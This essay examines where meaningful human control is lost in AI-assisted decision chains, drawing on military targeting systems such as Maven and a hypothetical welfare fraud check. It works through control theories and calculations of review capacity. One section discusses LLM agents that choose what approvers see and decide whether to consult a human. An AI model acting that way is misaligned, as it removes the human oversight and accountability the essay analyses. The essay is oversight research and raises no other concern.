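# Where Meaningful Human Control Is Lost in AI-Assisted Decision Chains, and How Testing and Simulation Can Locate It

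## Decision chains and what it means to control one

A decision chain is the ordered series of steps from collecting data to acting on a decision and checking the result. In many chains, an AI tool called a decision-support system now gathers the information, ranks the cases or recommends what to do, and a person formally decides. Armies use these systems to choose targets, hospitals to read scans, and welfare agencies to pick out claims that look fraudulent. People have meaningful human control over such a chain when they can understand, judge and change what the system does, and can answer for the result. Someone who approves every recommendation without being able to examine it lacks this control, because the system determines the outcome. The difficulty is finding the steps where this happens.

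The Maven Smart System, software that the company Palantir makes for the US military, is one example. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how American forces used it in 2026. Maven collected radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, and interpreted them by combining them into a single picture of the battlefield. It then recommended the unit best placed to strike a given target, the munitions to use and the line of attack. The fourth step is approval. In a Pentagon demonstration that Al-Monitor (2026) described, the software presented a commander with options. At the fifth step, the chosen unit strikes. Defense One (2026) also lists the assessment of strike damage among Maven's core functions.

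A simple fraud check at a welfare agency can run through the same five steps. The agency collects records of income, address and household. A model interprets them by estimating how likely each claim is to be fraudulent, then recommends suspending the highest-scoring claims. A caseworker approves or dismisses each recommendation, and the agency then stops or continues the payments.

In both chains, the human decision comes at step four, when much may already have been decided. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, point out that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its user sees. Likewise, the caseworker never looks at the claims the model passed over. Adding a second approver does not necessarily fix this. In the Israeli chain that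 Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* outlines, analysts received AI-generated targeting reports, decided whether each object qualified as a target, and passed their finding to a higher-level intelligence officer who could confirm the strike. If such an officer sees only the analyst's conclusion, the confirmation adds no new check.

Control in this sense means control over particular decisions, such as a strike or a suspended payment. Whether AI systems could escape human control altogether is a separate subject. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) illustrates this distinction with a case that CNN reported in September 2026. During the war with Iran, an analyst using AI misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and US forces prepared to board it, believing it carried components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft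 were already in the air when someone found the error. People made the decisions, relying on a false report, and no software acted on its own.

### Review, reasoning and override

A person controls a recommendation only as far as they can review it, reason about it and override it in time. Reviewing means seeing what the recommendation is based on and checking that against independent evidence, such as the original image or a second source. Reasoning means working out what should follow, ethically as well as factually. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no formula determines when harm is excessive. A caseworker must likewise judge whether an undeclared payment was fraud or a mistake, and whether the suspicion justifies cutting off a family's income while the agency investigates. Overriding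 means rejecting or changing the recommendation while that can still alter the outcome. A point of control loss is a step at which people can no longer review, reason about or override a recommendation in time to change the outcome.

Any of the three can fail while the others hold. An officer may have a stop button and all afternoon to think, but a screen that shows only a map marker and a confidence score. The officer has the authority to refuse but can only guess when to use it. If the same officer has the full file, with the images, their dates and the intercepted messages, but only forty seconds to decide, there is too little time to read it.

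Fixing one failure can cause another. On a panel at an international summit on military AI in The Hague, Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO described this trade-off (Woodcock, 2023, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*). Users who cannot explain how a system reached its advice may follow it blindly, but giving them too much explanation leaves them no time to consider it.

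Reasoning can fail even with ample evidence and time. Suppose the form requires the caseworker to check only whether the bank record matches the claim. It does not match, so the caseworker correctly confirms the flag, but nobody has considered whether suspension is fair. On the same panel, Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made a similar point about military decisions. A system that detects a weapon in someone's hands, or the outline of a tank, produces a technical proxy. Whether an attack on that person or tank would be lawful at that moment depends on behaviour and the presence of civilians, among other things. An officer who checks only whether the detection is accurate, however carefully, has not made the judgment the law requires.

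A reviewer may also examine the evidence and reach the right decision too late, because the payment run has closed or the missile has been launched.

The usual example of all three capacities working is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 received a computerised warning of an American missile launch. He had 30 minutes, judged the alarm a malfunction and did not pass it up the chain. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), attribute the outcome to Petrov's understanding of the limits of the machine's analysis. They doubt that a successor could do the same, since automated systems now decide in milliseconds, and they ask whether anyone today would have Petrov's power to override. This is only one case, and people remember it because it ended well, but it shows that an officer needs to know how the system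 fails, have time to judge the alarm, and hold a post from which one person's doubt can stop the process, all at once.

### How "human control" became "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of a dispute over how little "human control" might mean. In March 2013 a British minister told Parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. That did not fit easily with a doctrine note the Ministry of Defence had published two years earlier. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who may authorise an attack. The ministry thought it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fired based on its own sensors, and that this would be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

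Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons, objected in *Killer Robots* (2013) that a human sets certain parameters of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of human control in that sense rules out nothing. It asked the government to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed the minimum requirements. Operators and planners need information about the target area, the objectives and the likely effects of the weapon, and why any specific object "has been suggested as a target". A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

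*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the term "meaningful human control", though others had already spoken of "human control". The term spread under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose member states meet in Geneva. At a meeting of experts there in May 2014, many states welcomed the concept as a basis for discussion, and others thought it needed more work.

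Under the narrower of two notions of control, a human controls a decision if someone can approve or stop it. The broader notion also requires ethical judgment and a real capacity to intervene, which depends on what the person knows and how long they have. Article 36 based its case on the difference. Article 36 (2015) told British members of Parliament that control must be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction, and Article 36 (2016) held that pressing "fire" in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not human control in any substantive sense. An inspector applying the narrower notion need only find a signature or a button, while one applying the broader notion must find out what the signer could see, what they were free to consider, and what they could still change.

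Critics said early on that "meaningful" was too vague to be useful. UNIDIR noted that some people take control to mean a human operator making every critical decision, while others think reliable design can provide control without a human approving each attack. Article 36 replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states spelled out the elements of control, and that spelling them out was the point. A more awkward objection, which UNIDIR takes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, is that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards that participants proposed at the 2014 meeting. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the broad notion as a pass-or-fail legal rule. It matters less for finding the weak steps in a chain, because an analyst can report that control is weak at one step without concluding that the whole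 system is illegitimate.

Klaudia Klonowska, an international lawyer on the panel that Woodcock recorded, went further and doubted the concept itself. Klonowska argued that people who talk of "control" assume that humans stand above the machine and judge independently, whereas in practice nobody can cleanly separate the machine's influence from the person's own thinking. The term also invites a yes-or-no answer, when much depends on circumstances such as whether the user has one hour to decide or five. Klonowska is right about the yes-or-no answer, and the remedy is to ask how much control a person has at particular steps. The problem of mixed influence is harder to solve, because an officer's agreement with a recommendation is, by itself, weak evidence that the officer judged it independently.

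### The position, the moment and the habit

Much official language describes a person's position in relation to a system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, so nothing happens if nobody responds. With a human on the loop, a person watches and may intervene, and the action goes ahead if nobody responds. The American Patriot air-defence missile can operate either way. In its manual mode, as Blanchard and Bruun describe it, the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected. In its "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without the operator, who can at most watch and step in.

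Inattention is more dangerous on the loop than in it, and Leins and Kaspersen expect it to be common there, because people who supervise largely autonomous systems get bored and their attention drifts. But being in the loop does not guarantee control. A person who must approve each of several hundred recommendations in a shift may have less real control than a well-informed supervisor watching one.

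People can also exercise control at different times. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, in which people set limits and instructions before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it arises. People planning ahead have time to deliberate but know less about the situation in which their decisions will take effect. People deciding in real time know more about the situation, if the system passes that information on, but may have no time to think. The paper therefore recommends settling as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping real-time control for late adjustments.

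How far prior control extends is a matter of judgment. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature acts on a looser instruction, and an unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat acts on a looser one still. Van Diggelen and colleagues do not think anyone can draw an exact boundary between a machine that executes a human decision and one that makes its own. At the welfare agency, an official exercises prior control by choosing the score above which the model flags a claim. That official may do more to determine who loses money than any caseworker does.

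Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available evidence against it. Blanchard and Bruun, drawing on the political scientist Ingvild Bode, describe it as placing more trust in automated outputs than in one's own critical thinking, and they warn that it can turn a user into a passive approver. Because the bias involves disregarding available evidence, a reviewer who sees only the recommendation and follows it has not shown it, and training that person to be more sceptical would achieve little. Keating calls the Chinese ship report a seeming textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the public account does not explain how the analyst used the AI or what contrary evidence was available, so a lack of information could explain the mistake equally well.

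### Why decision support came into the debate

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system gives its output to a person, who interprets it and acts. Blanchard and Bruun compare what happens when each misidentifies a civilian as a combatant. The autonomous weapon attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the decision-support system's error causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

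In principle, decision support has a built-in safeguard in the person who makes the decision, and diplomats spent most of their time on the weapons. Researchers extended the idea of meaningful human control to decision support because the safeguard depends on how well that person can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output. Van Diggelen and colleagues gave the example of software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, which fires nothing but may well lead someone further down the chain to use force. Davison, at the Hague panel, warned that the human could become a spectator or "rubber stamp" in decisions to end a life. The 2013 list already covered this problem, because its requirement to know why an object has been suggested as a target applies to any system that makes such suggestions, armed or not.

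The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to distinguish. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports from conversations with Palantir representatives that parts of the software behind Maven can run automatically until an operator approves a target, after which the system links sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. If approval is the last human act before the weapon fires and it involves no real judgment, the chain differs very little from an autonomous weapon.

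Speed adds to the pressure on that one step. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. That is an average of more than one target every 90 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, because many people can review targets in parallel and planners may have approved some well beforehand. Witnesses nonetheless told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

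The Geneva talks are still about weapons. In November 2026 the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave their expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and will decide its legal form later. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the ICRC regretted the outcome and again called for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A system that waits for an officer to tap "approve" falls outside that definition, even if the officer knows very little about what they are approving.

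## What theories of control require, and where they predict its loss

An officer who taps "approve" causes the strike, in the sense that it would not have happened otherwise. Theories of meaningful human control all require more than that, but they differ on what else is needed, so they predict that control will be lost at different steps of the same chain.

### What there is to lose

People who warn of losing control to AI seldom define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because they could not reliably win.

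Someone in control needs four things. They must be able to set goals and change the ones that fail. They need a working control loop, in which they sense what is happening, decide, intervene, and sense again. They need what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to cope with whatever their surroundings produce. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must fit the goals of the whole.

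A caseworker running the welfare agency's fraud check could lack any of these. If the screen shows only a fraud score, the caseworker cannot sense much. If 300 flags arrive on a day when there is time to read 40, the caseworker lacks variety. Chin and colleagues also separate what a system can do from what it will do. An organisation chart would show a caseworker's legal power to dismiss any flag, but not the office guidance under which the caseworker might never dismiss one with a high score.

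Control in this sense is relative to a person and a level. A minister who wanted lower spending may be fully in control of the fraud check while the caseworker controls nothing in it, so any claim that control is lost at some point has to name who has lost control of what. A person can also lose control without the software gaining it, since too many flags are enough to cause the loss. But this definition only concerns whether people get what they want, so an agency that set out to save money by suspending innocent families, and reliably did so, would count as in control. Asking whether anyone considered the families requires a theory that includes moral reasons.

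### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) base their theory of control on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobe who sees that someone in the street needs help, but cannot go out, fails to respond to a reason they recognise. A brainwashed person acts on a process that is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this account to decisions that people make through machines. When an officer relies on targeting software, the software is part of the process by which the officer decides.

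Their tracking condition requires the whole decision-making system, including the people in it, to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the test for "respond" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a method tracks whether children are present at a target if it would report them if they were there and would not report them if they weren't. A method that gives the right answer once can still fail this test if its output would not have changed with the facts. The system's behaviour must also change with the commander's reasons, so that a report of children stops the attack.

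One of their examples shows why accuracy can mislead. An image classifier sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. To find it, a tester has to change only the fact that matters and see whether the answer changes.

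The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand both what it does and may cause, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who is incapable at the moment of the crash but responsible for the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a weapon could fail the condition even if everyone acts in good faith. The programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one meets both requirements.

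In the fraud check, the two conditions can fail at different steps. Suppose the model learned from past investigations, which mostly looked at households with irregular earnings. The model will then flag irregular earnings whether or not there is fraud, so tracking fails at the interpretation step. The caseworker could still restore tracking at approval, because the theory counts the caseworker as part of the system, but only if the file shows the earnings and the rules let the caseworker act on them. Tracing fails at approval if the data team knows about the problem but considers suspensions the caseworkers' responsibility, and the caseworkers accept that responsibility but believe the score is nearly certain. Telling the caseworkers about the problem would restore tracing.

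The theory does not settle whose reasons are relevant, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede. A minister may be concerned about the cost of fraud and a claimant about paying next week's rent, so two inspectors could agree on every fact about the agency and still disagree about whether its system tracks the right reasons. Meeting the theory's two conditions also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both, and is culpable because of that control.

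### From conditions to design

A group at Delft University of Technology that included van den Hoven turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can act on. Their paper, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), illustrates the properties with self-driving cars and with a hiring system that scores recorded interviews on facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidates receive an explanation of the scores. The properties apply equally to the fraud check.

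The system should have an explicit "moral operational design domain", a statement of the situations in which it can operate and those in which it ought to. For example, the agency might decide that no household with a seriously ill member should go through automated screening. If nobody has written that limit down, the chain fails at collection, when the household's records enter the model.

People and software should also have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In the hiring case, the employer and the trained model may mean different things by "creativity". At the agency, a score of 0.9 might mean that a claim looks more suspicious than 90 per cent of claims, while the caseworker reads it as a 90 per cent chance of fraud. If only one claim in a hundred is fraudulent, that reading would greatly overstate the risk. This failure occurs at the recommendation step,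 when the caseworker sees the score.

The remaining properties concern responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, which includes having the tools and the time. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give the example of a manager who has the final say over whom to hire but merely signs off the AI's recommendations. A caseworker who has full power to dismiss flags but only two minutes per file is in the same position, and the chain fails at approval. There should also be explicit links between the system's actions and human decisions. People should know when they are making a morally loaded decision, and anyone investigating a harm should be able to find the decisions that led to it. If the agency's log names the caseworker who clicked but not the official who chose the cut-off score, a family whose payments stop may trace the action to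 the wrong person.

So an agency that puts all its safeguards at the approval step does not address most of these failures. The properties cannot yet serve as a test. The group developed them through structured brainstorming across engineering, philosophy and design, and did not try them on a working system. It also says that checking whether a system stays within its moral domain requires deliberation and has no yes-or-no answer. An inspector can use the properties to decide where to look, but not to measure how serious the problems there are.

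### When checking uses up the time that speed saved

The Delft list includes time only as one part of ability. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) make it central in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, and they distinguish two reasons why an approver may have too little of it. In nuclear early warning, time is inherently scarce because a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. In target approval, commanders can make time scarce by demanding that people keep pace with the machine, as press reports say happened when the Israeli military approved targets in Gaza.

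Amoroso and colleagues argue that somebody must still check the output of AI used in early warning, and that the check could be slow. They are answering advocates who say that faster analysis of sensor data would leave leaders more of the half hour in which to think. They give three reasons why the check could be slow. First, high accuracy in testing is a statistical fact about many cases and cannot establish whether a particular alarm is the rare false one, so with nuclear war at stake, every alarm needs checking. Second, AI systems make mistakes that human perception would easily avoid, as researchers have shown by constructing inputs that fool them, so the checkers cannot assume that errors will be obvious. Third, judging whether an alarm is true may require understanding what produced it, which is difficult when the processing is opaque.

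The time leaders have to think is the flight time minus the time spent on analysis and checking. Suppose AI cuts the analysis from eight minutes to one, but checking its result takes ten minutes longer than checking an ordinary alarm. The leaders then have three minutes less to think.

The argument depends on a comparison with ordinary alarms, and it is weakest there. Officers had to check warnings from older systems too, as Petrov did in 1983. Amoroso and colleagues give no figures for either kind of check, and they claim only that the extra time spent checking "may offset" the time gained from faster processing. That is enough to show that faster processing does not automatically give leaders more time, but not that AI warning would leave them with less. Skipping the check would easily secure the gain, but leaders would then spend the extra minutes reasoning about an attack that nobody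 had confirmed was happening.

Induced scarcity works through incentives as well as time pressure. When software produces targets faster than people can examine them, a queue forms, and superiors may reward those who clear it. Amoroso and colleagues add that an officer who wrongly overrides the system is held personally responsible, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the system. Hurried people also tend to judge by what is in front of them, and the recommended target is on the screen while the evidence against it usually takes effort to find. The chapter calls the result a "procedural façade of control", in which a person is present at the decision point but cannot act as a check on the system.

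The distinction matters most for remedies. A commander can end induced scarcity by dropping the quota, but early-warning staff can only prepare better for the half hour they have. The distinction is less clear in battle, because a commander who slows down may lose to an enemy who does not, and Amoroso and colleagues recognise that competition between armies drives the tempo. A welfare agency cannot justify its deadlines this way, because it or its government sets them.

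For decision-support systems in general, they propose that people must be able to assess whether the system's perceptions are true, form considered judgments about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. These requirements are close to review, reasoning and override. The proposal gives no durations for these steps, so someone would have to measure them for each chain.

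### Agents that choose what the approver sees

Amoroso and colleagues look for the loss of control at the moment a recommendation reaches a person. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that control may already have been lost by then. ("Kill chain" is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it.) The paper is about agents in which a large language model breaks a goal into steps, calls on tools such as databases and sensors, assesses the results, and repeats the cycle until it reaches the goal. Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies already use such agents to merge battlefield data, but in its AI strategy of January 2026 the Pentagon promised agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

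Suppose a commander believes that one of several trucks holds a hostage and asks in plain language which one. An older system could answer only if someone had programmed it in advance to look for hostages, and it would consult people at thresholds its makers had already fixed. An agent could interpret the request, find that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, send another drone to look, and identify the truck most likely to hold the hostage. In doing so, it would decide which sensors to rely on, how much evidence was enough, and whether to consult a human.

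Davidovic attributes this shift to four features: initiative, interpretation, the ability to turn goals into sub-goals, and a memory that the agent updates as it works. Memory has the least obvious effect. If tree shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent may accept lower confidence the next time it sees that vehicle under trees. The agent can then treat two situations differently even though they look identical to the officer, who cannot easily tell a well-founded adjustment from a mistake.

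The argument's next premise is that human judgment should, at a minimum, be part of an ordinary explanation of why this target was hit and not another. That explanation is usually about how someone gathered, merged and interpreted the data. If AI agents do this work, human judgment is no longer part of the explanation, and control is lost at the collection and interpretation steps, however careful the approver is.

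One of the three objections Davidovic considers is that developers and testers exercised their judgment before anyone deployed the agent. Davidovic accepts that people need not decide at every step, but replies that the agent reworks the intentions of both developers and commanders as circumstances change, until neither explains the outcome. The paper leaves open how much distance from those intentions is too much. Another objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic replies that only another AI system could keep up, and a person supervising that second system would be judging whether it performs as expected, not whether the truck holds a hostage. Davidovic does not rule out that this might be enough for some purposes.

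The last objection is that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with the example of a prosecutor who receives a file from a police officer. The officer reports that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but omits a video that proves an alibi. Although the prosecutor writes and files the charges, the officer's omission explains why an innocent person is charged.

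This is a strong argument against locating all control in the approval step, but it also applies to human analysts, who have always filtered what commanders see. When an agent does the filtering, no person makes the selection, which creates a serious tracing problem because nobody can be asked why the alibi is missing. The analogy also suggests a partial remedy. A prosecutor who can open the full police file may find the video, and an approver who can see the discarded sensor readings regains some capacity for review, given enough time and some idea of what to look for.

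Davidovic's claim that control cannot survive is also stronger than the argument supports. Davidovic says that a language model will interpret even the explicit rules programmers write for consulting a human, but also recommends controls that no language model interprets. A gate in ordinary code that halts the agent at a fixed point would give people back some of the initiative, though the agent would still interpret the evidence for them, since they would be reading its account.

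### Control without anyone watching

Wood (2026) argues that people can control an autonomous weapon without being involved at or near the moment of attack, even if nobody can recall the weapon after launch. Much of the campaign against autonomous weapons assumes otherwise. A commander can limit such a weapon through its hardware, where and when it is used, and the profile of the targets it may attack. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon with radar, acoustic and seismic sensors that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this sends it out at night, away from farms and building sites. Wood adopts a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and holds that human control belongs in the policy loop.

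Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not have to be close to the event, but they doubt that existing military procedures ensure that commanders understand the weapons well enough. Wood disagrees with them about tracking. Wood's example is a thermostat set to 72°F, which cannot detect that a visiting colleague will fall ill if the room is too cold, yet remains under its owner's control. If the colleague falls ill, the owner was forgetful. This is a good objection to requiring a device to recognise moral reasons by itself, but it is weaker against the tracking condition, which applies to the device together with its users and the rules around it.

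Control in advance does well on two of the three capacities. The commander can review the weapon's known limits and the intelligence about the area, and has time to reason about the risk to civilians. But the commander cannot override the weapon after launch, so this form of control depends on the facts staying the same and would fail if refugees fled on tractors that night. Wood accepts that such mistakes can happen, but says they show a lack of control over outcomes, which nobody ever has, rather than over the weapon. The position also assumes that commanders act in good faith and know their equipment, and it excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Advance control is easier to defend at the welfare agency because an official who set the cut-off badly can restore the payments, though a family may have missed its rent by then.

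Wood is more critical of decision-support systems than of autonomous weapons. Wood argues that a weapon used within well-chosen limits extends its user's will, but that using a decision-support system encourages people to offload theirs, even when they make every final choice, because the recommendation comes first and frames all their later thinking. The person launching a weapon must think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas the person receiving a recommendation comes in only after the system has produced it. Wood uses this difference to answer the objection that an officer who sets a decision-support system's parameters does the same thing as one who sets a weapon's limits.

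That reply compares a conscientious commander with a careless analyst, but a hurried commander can reuse yesterday's settings, and a careful analyst can write down an independent assessment before opening the recommendation. Wood concedes that design and training make a large difference. Whether someone is extending or offloading therefore seems to depend on how they work, and either can happen with either kind of system.

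### Whether a human in the loop serves its purpose

People usually want a human in the loop for the sake of safety, human dignity or clear responsibility. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, asks whether having one achieves these aims. Whether it improves safety is an empirical question. If a ship's missile defence protects the crew better without an operator, safety is not a reason to add one.

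A less familiar argument is that testing can lead developers to weaken operators' capacity to review a system. Developers evaluate the system and its operators together, and when the two perform badly, they often change what the operators see. Davidovic imagines test staff who distrust correct identifications whenever something resembling a school bus is nearby. The developers remove the distracting detail, the staff accept the identifications, and accuracy rises. The staff now agree with the system more often because they know less. They can still override it, but they have lost some of their capacity to review it, and the loss appears in the accuracy figures as an improvement. To reveal it, a tester would need to plant a known mistake, called a seeded error, that the removed detail would have helped the staff catch.

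Davidovic also sees no moral difference between choosing one target and describing a class of targets in an area, if the information is equally good. The argument depends mostly on that condition. A description written in the morning may no longer be accurate in the afternoon, and a person who looks again at the moment of attack can notice the change. If that person sees only what the machine sees, Davidovic's point stands.

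Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, predict that human approval will break down in high-intensity war, even though a human will formally remain in the loop. Recommendations will arrive faster than people can judge them, and approvers who cannot slow the flow will improvise. They may approve recommendations in bundles instead of reviewing each one, or defer to the system without reasoning about its advice. They may also make unauthorized changes to its settings so that it acts more often without asking, which removes the chance to override it.

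Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons able to kill without human approval are probably inevitable. They base this on the psychology of people under strain and a few reported cases, and offer no measurements. The same premises would also support slowing the decision chain or sending fewer recommendations through it, unless the enemy's speed really does determine how quickly decisions must be made. A commander who blames the enemy for twenty-second approvals should be able to show that the targets would have escaped during a longer review.

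## Calculating how much a human reviewer can change

If r recommendations arrive per hour and each takes t hours to review properly, the chain needs at least r × t reviewers to keep up.

Suppose the welfare agency's model flags 60 claims an hour and a caseworker needs ten minutes to review one properly. The agency then needs ten caseworkers who do nothing else. If it employs three, they have 180 minutes between them for each hour's flags. They can spend three minutes on every claim or review 18 of the 60 properly.

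Suppose too that one flag in ten is wrong, and that caseworkers catch 90 per cent of the errors when they have ten minutes per flag but only 20 per cent when they have three. Uncaught errors then make up 1 per cent of flags with ten caseworkers and 8 per cent with three, or nearly five families an hour. The model's accuracy, the caseworkers' training and their legal power to dismiss a flag are the same at both staffing levels.

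If the three caseworkers reviewed 18 claims an hour properly and approved the other 42 unread, they would let through about 4.4 errors an hour instead of 4.8. If the 42 waited in a queue while payments continued, errors would fall to about one every five or six hours, but the queue would grow by 42 claims an hour. In this example, what happens to unreviewed claims affects the number of errors far more than how the caseworkers divide their time.

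The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that cases arrive evenly and that reviewers never rest. It also shows why speed alone is weak evidence that people have lost control. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work, which seven posts staffed round the clock could supply in a day. Reviewing each for an hour would require 42 posts. To judge whether there was time to review the targets, an investigator would need to know how many people were reviewing and how many recommendations they rejected, since those took time too.

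The catch rates in the example are invented, and real ones have to be measured in experiments. Catch rates also depend on what the screen shows, since extra time does not help a caseworker who sees only a fraud score.

### How errors survive a chain

Most chains have more than one check. The chance that an error gets through them all is the product of the chances that each step misses an error that reaches it. In another invented example, an analyst catches 50 per cent of false targets, a senior officer catches 30 per cent of those that reach them, and a commander, who sees only the officer's conclusion, catches none. The share that gets through is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35, or 35 per cent. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, 3.5 per cent of all its recommendations are errors that nobody stops.

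Removing one person at a time shows whose review changes the outcome. Without the analyst, 70 per cent of errors survive, and without the officer, 50 per cent do. Without the commander, 35 per cent survive, the same as with everyone in place. The commander has the most authority in this chain, yet for errors of this kind the commander's approval is a point of control loss. If the commander were shown the evidence and then caught 30 per cent of the errors that reached that stage, survival would fall to about 25 per cent.

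The calculation assumes that an error the analyst missed is no harder for the officer to catch than any other. This is often false, because a blurred image that misleads one person will probably mislead the next. Suppose the analyst and the officer are tested separately on the same set of errors, and the analyst catches 50 per cent and the officer 30 per cent. If the officer catches only errors that the analyst also catches, half of all errors survive, and removing the officer makes no difference. If they catch entirely different errors, only 20 per cent survive. The separate tests therefore show only that between 20 and 50 per cent of errors survive both reviews.

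A tester can avoid the assumption by seeding errors at the start of the chain and recording where each one is caught, if anywhere. The officer's catch rate then covers only the errors that the analyst missed, which is the rate the calculation needs. The calculation may still misjudge the effect of actually removing the officer, because an analyst who knows that nobody else will check may work more carefully.

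### How much of the outcome comes from the person

To calculate a catch rate, someone must know which recommendations were wrong. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that does not require this. They define the human share of causal responsibility as

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the final action. Y₁ to Yₘ are the measurements the system collects, Yₐ is its analysis (the probability it gives to each possible state of the world), and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The vertical bar means "given". The top of the fraction is the uncertainty about the final action that remains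 once the measurements, analysis and selected action are known. In the model, this remaining uncertainty comes from the human reviewer.

For a system that gives a yes-or-no recommendation, Y, the formula simplifies to H(Z | Y) / H(Z). Suppose the fraud model recommends suspension for half of all claims, and the caseworker departs from its advice one time in ten, equally often in each direction. Half the claims still end in suspension, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Given the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.47 bits, so the caseworker's share is 47 per cent. If the caseworker departed from the advice only one time in a hundred, the share would be 8 per cent.

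A score of 0 means that the system's outputs fully determine the action, and a score of 1 means that the action is independent of them. The score measures influence over outcomes, not the quality of the decision, and it cannot replace a check on whether review took place. A caseworker who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score 1. One who always did the opposite of the model's advice would score 0, and so would one who studied every file and agreed each time because the model was right.

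The score also depends on which cases the analyst counts. If the caseworker sees only flagged claims, the recommendation is always "suspend", so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the decision. The short formula would then give a score of 1 even if the caseworker dismissed only one flag in a thousand. A sensible score has to include the claims that the model did not flag.

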